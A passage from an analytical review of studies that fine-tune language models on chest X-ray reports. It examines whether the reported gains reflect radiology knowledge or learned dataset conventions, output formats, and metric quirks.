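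Some test reports may also have appeared word for word in training, because the 3,599 reports contain only 2,842 distinct texts. The team kept patients from appearing in both sets but did not check for repeated wording. Rad-Linter's result shows that a small model can learn one set of conventions and an output format very well, but it can't show that the model learned any radiology, because the training and test labels come from the same rules.

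### What happens when the labelling rules change

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *ChestPheNoT*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on 22,000 MIMIC-CXR reports to list each finding with its status and a supporting quotation, using status labels from CheXbert, the older trained labeller. They then tested the models on three human-labelled sets of reports. The first used the same categories as the training data. The second came from the same hospital but followed the labelling rules of *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models and multi-type annotations*. The third also followed those rules but came from a different institution.

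| Macro F1 for status | Same hospital, same rules | Same hospital, other rules | Other hospital, other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model, untrained | 52.2 | 43.8 | 37.5 |
| The same model, trained | 89.8 | 67.5 | 58.7 |
| Gain from training | 37.6 | 23.7 | 21.2 |
| CheXbert | 94.8 | 66.9 | 56.9 |

When the rules changed but the reports still came from the same hospital, the gain from training shrank by 14 points. The most likely explanation is that this part of the gain came from learning one dataset's conventions. Changing the hospital as well reduced the gain by only another 2.5 points. These are rough estimates, because the sets also differ in size and in their mix of findings.

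The remaining gain of 21 points is the best evidence here that training teaches something general, but the model may have learned how to produce the required output rather than anything about radiology. The untrained model had one worked example of the structured list with exact quotations, which small models are bad at producing. Before training, the version with 0.5 billion parameters scored between 11.6 and 18.0.

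Comparing the trained model with much larger untrained ones reduces the role of format, since large models follow instructions better. The trained model beat Llama 3.3 70B by 11.2 points under the familiar rules but trailed it by 0.9 points at the other hospital. It beat Qwen2.5-72B on all three sets, by 4.0 to 9.6 points.

The rules differ on change words. The other scheme can count a finding as uncertain if the report says only that it is "stable" or "unchanged", presumably because the reader doesn't know what it looked like before. Yu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1, to judge whether each quotation supported the label, and told it not to accept such words as evidence of uncertainty. About two-thirds of the evidence that their model quoted for uncertain findings relied on these words, so GPT-4.1 rejected it even though the labels matched the answer key.

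This helps explain why the trained model scored so low on uncertain findings. The team counted a finding as correct only if the status was right and the judge accepted the quotation. The small model, trained on 22,000 reports, had an F1 of 82.6 for findings that were present and 18.2 for uncertain ones. Training brought it about level on uncertain findings with the larger Qwen2.5-72B, which had 18.9 with no training on the task.

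### Uncertain findings in the 2025 labeller study

Abdullah and Kim also report scores that seem to show good performance on uncertain findings. Their fine-tuned model, which scored about the same as CheXbert on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, had an average F1 of 0.9014 over positive, negative and uncertain labels and 0.8708 over positive and negative labels alone. They give no separate score for uncertain findings. If the overall figure is the plain mean of three scores, the missing one is

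3 × 0.9014 − 2 × 0.8708 = 0.963

which would make uncertain findings the easiest to label. The same calculation gives 0.968 for CheXbert and 0.954 for CheXpert.

These scores are high because the study averages the F1 for "uncertain" with the F1 for "not uncertain", weighted by how common each is, and nearly all labels are "not uncertain". Yu and colleagues count 316 uncertain labels in almost the same set of reports, or about 3.5% of all possible labels. By my calculation from the standard F1 formula, a program that never answered "uncertain" would score about 0.95.

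The trained model's 0.963 is barely better than that, so the study provides no evidence that training taught the model to recognise hedges. The study also didn't compare the model with an untrained version, so it can't show any gain from training.

### Finding errors that GPT-4 had inserted

In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025) trained models to proofread reports. GPT-4 wrote 828 pairs of invented reports, one version correct and the other with errors, and inserted errors into 307 real reports from MIMIC-CXR. In a typical negation error, the findings mention a pleural effusion and the impression rules one out. The team trained Llama 3 70B on about 80% of the reports and tested it on the rest. The counts below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

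| | Negation errors found, of 80 | False alarms | F1 | Interval-change errors found, of 33 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 47 | 12 | 0.676 | 20 | 20 | 0.548 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained | 55 | 8 | 0.769 | 21 | 2 | 0.750 |
| GPT-4, untrained | 60 | 22 | 0.741 | 21 | 11 | 0.646 |

Training raised the F1 for interval-change errors by 20 points, almost entirely by cutting false alarms from 20 to 2. The trained model found only one more error than the untrained one. The prompt named the category without defining it, and the study uses "interval change" for almost any altered detail. In one of its examples, a consolidation on one side becomes "bilateral pneumonia" in the impression, an error that doesn't involve an earlier image. An untrained model has to guess what the category covers, so the gain seems to come mostly from learning how the study uses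 the term.

The gain on negation is harder to dismiss, because the meaning of "no" doesn't depend on the dataset. The trained model found eight more negation errors with fewer false alarms, and a smaller trained version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, did better still (0.803). But untrained GPT-4 found more of the errors than the trained 70B model, although it also raised more false alarms. The labels were also unreliable. A radiologist and a trainee checked 48 of the invented reports with negation errors and agreed that GPT-4 had inserted the intended error in only 30.

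The models did much worse on real reports. Sun and colleagues ran the trained Llama and GPT-4 on 55,339 reports from a New York hospital, and both models flagged the same kind of error in 606 of them. Two radiologists checked 50 of the flagged reports for each kind of error. Both confirmed the error in only 12 of the 50 negation cases and 15 of the 50 interval-change cases. At least one confirmed it in 31 and 46, respectively. Precision was bound to fall, since real errors are much rarer than the inserted ones. The radiologists also disagreed on 31 of the 50 interval-change cases, so the category isn't clear to experts either.

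Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the trained model's F1 for interval-change errors from 0.750 to between 0.549 and 0.642, depending on the examples. Yifan Peng, one of the researchers, says in RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* that the team had expected examples to improve accuracy. He also warns that a trained model may fit its training data too closely and do worse on new data.

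### Answers of the right length

Much of the gain from training can come from the form of the answer. Ranjit and colleagues trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model on tasks from MIMIC-CXR and on questions drawn from Radiopaedia, an online reference for radiologists. Its F1 for labelling abnormalities rose from 76.7 to 93.4, but the test labels came from the same source as some of its training labels.

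On the Radiopaedia questions, training raised F1 only from 32.9 to 40.3. The gain was small because precision rose from 21% to 43% while recall, the share of words in the reference answers that the model's answers contained, fell from 77% to 38%. Training had made the answers shorter and closer to the expected form. Ranjit and colleagues take the untrained model's high recall as a sign that it already knew a reasonable amount of radiology, though a long answer will also match more words by chance.

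Sinha and McDonald found a similar pattern in much stronger models. On RadQA, where a model has to quote the answer from a report, a small model trained on the dataset has a published F1 of 0.775. All 13 models without that training scored lower. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.748, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.714.

Only 1.9% of the untrained models' responses pointed to the wrong passage entirely, while 35.4% overlapped substantially with the reference answer but started or stopped at a different word. A model trained on RadQA can learn where its annotators tended to start and stop, a convention that would seldom matter to a doctor reading the answer. But these boundary differences don't explain all the errors, because on a measure that compares clinical content instead of exact words, the untrained models still reached only 73% of the agreement between two human annotators.

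### Medical training without radiology reports

The main evidence against training comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared a medically trained model, MedResearcher-R1, with Qwen2.5-32B, the general model it was built from. The medical model was worse at labelling change, with an overall F1 of 79.5 compared with 83.2. The team concludes that medical training does not always help with a specific task.

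The result is weak evidence about the effect of exposure to radiology reports. *MedResearcher-R1* (2025) describes training on about 2,100 synthetic research sessions, followed by reinforcement learning. In each session, a model answered a question about rare medical terms by searching databases and checking sources over many steps. The paper mentions no radiology reports. Wang and colleagues then tested the model on a very different task, choosing one of four labels for a single sentence. The result shows that general medical training doesn't teach a model to understand radiology wording, and that training for one format may hurt performance in another.

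MedGemma, Google's medical version of its general model Gemma 3, did best of the five open models on worsening, but Wang and colleagues did not test Gemma 3, so the medical training may not be the reason. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes four demonstrations of further training and says that only one, writing MIMIC-CXR reports, strictly required training on example outputs, "in order to capture the implicit reporting style", which is a convention of one hospital.

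The RadNLI comparison is still the closest thing to a direct test of exposure to radiology text. DoT5 was trained on such text, yet its expertise gap was about the same as GPT-4's.

Training could still help with some of the errors that Wang and colleagues found, such as Qwen2.5-32B's failure to count new findings as worsening. Adding four worked examples to the prompt made almost no difference to its progression labels, but training would use thousands. Training can't fix the 48 errors in which similar sentences had different reference labels, because the model would still lack the patient's earlier report.
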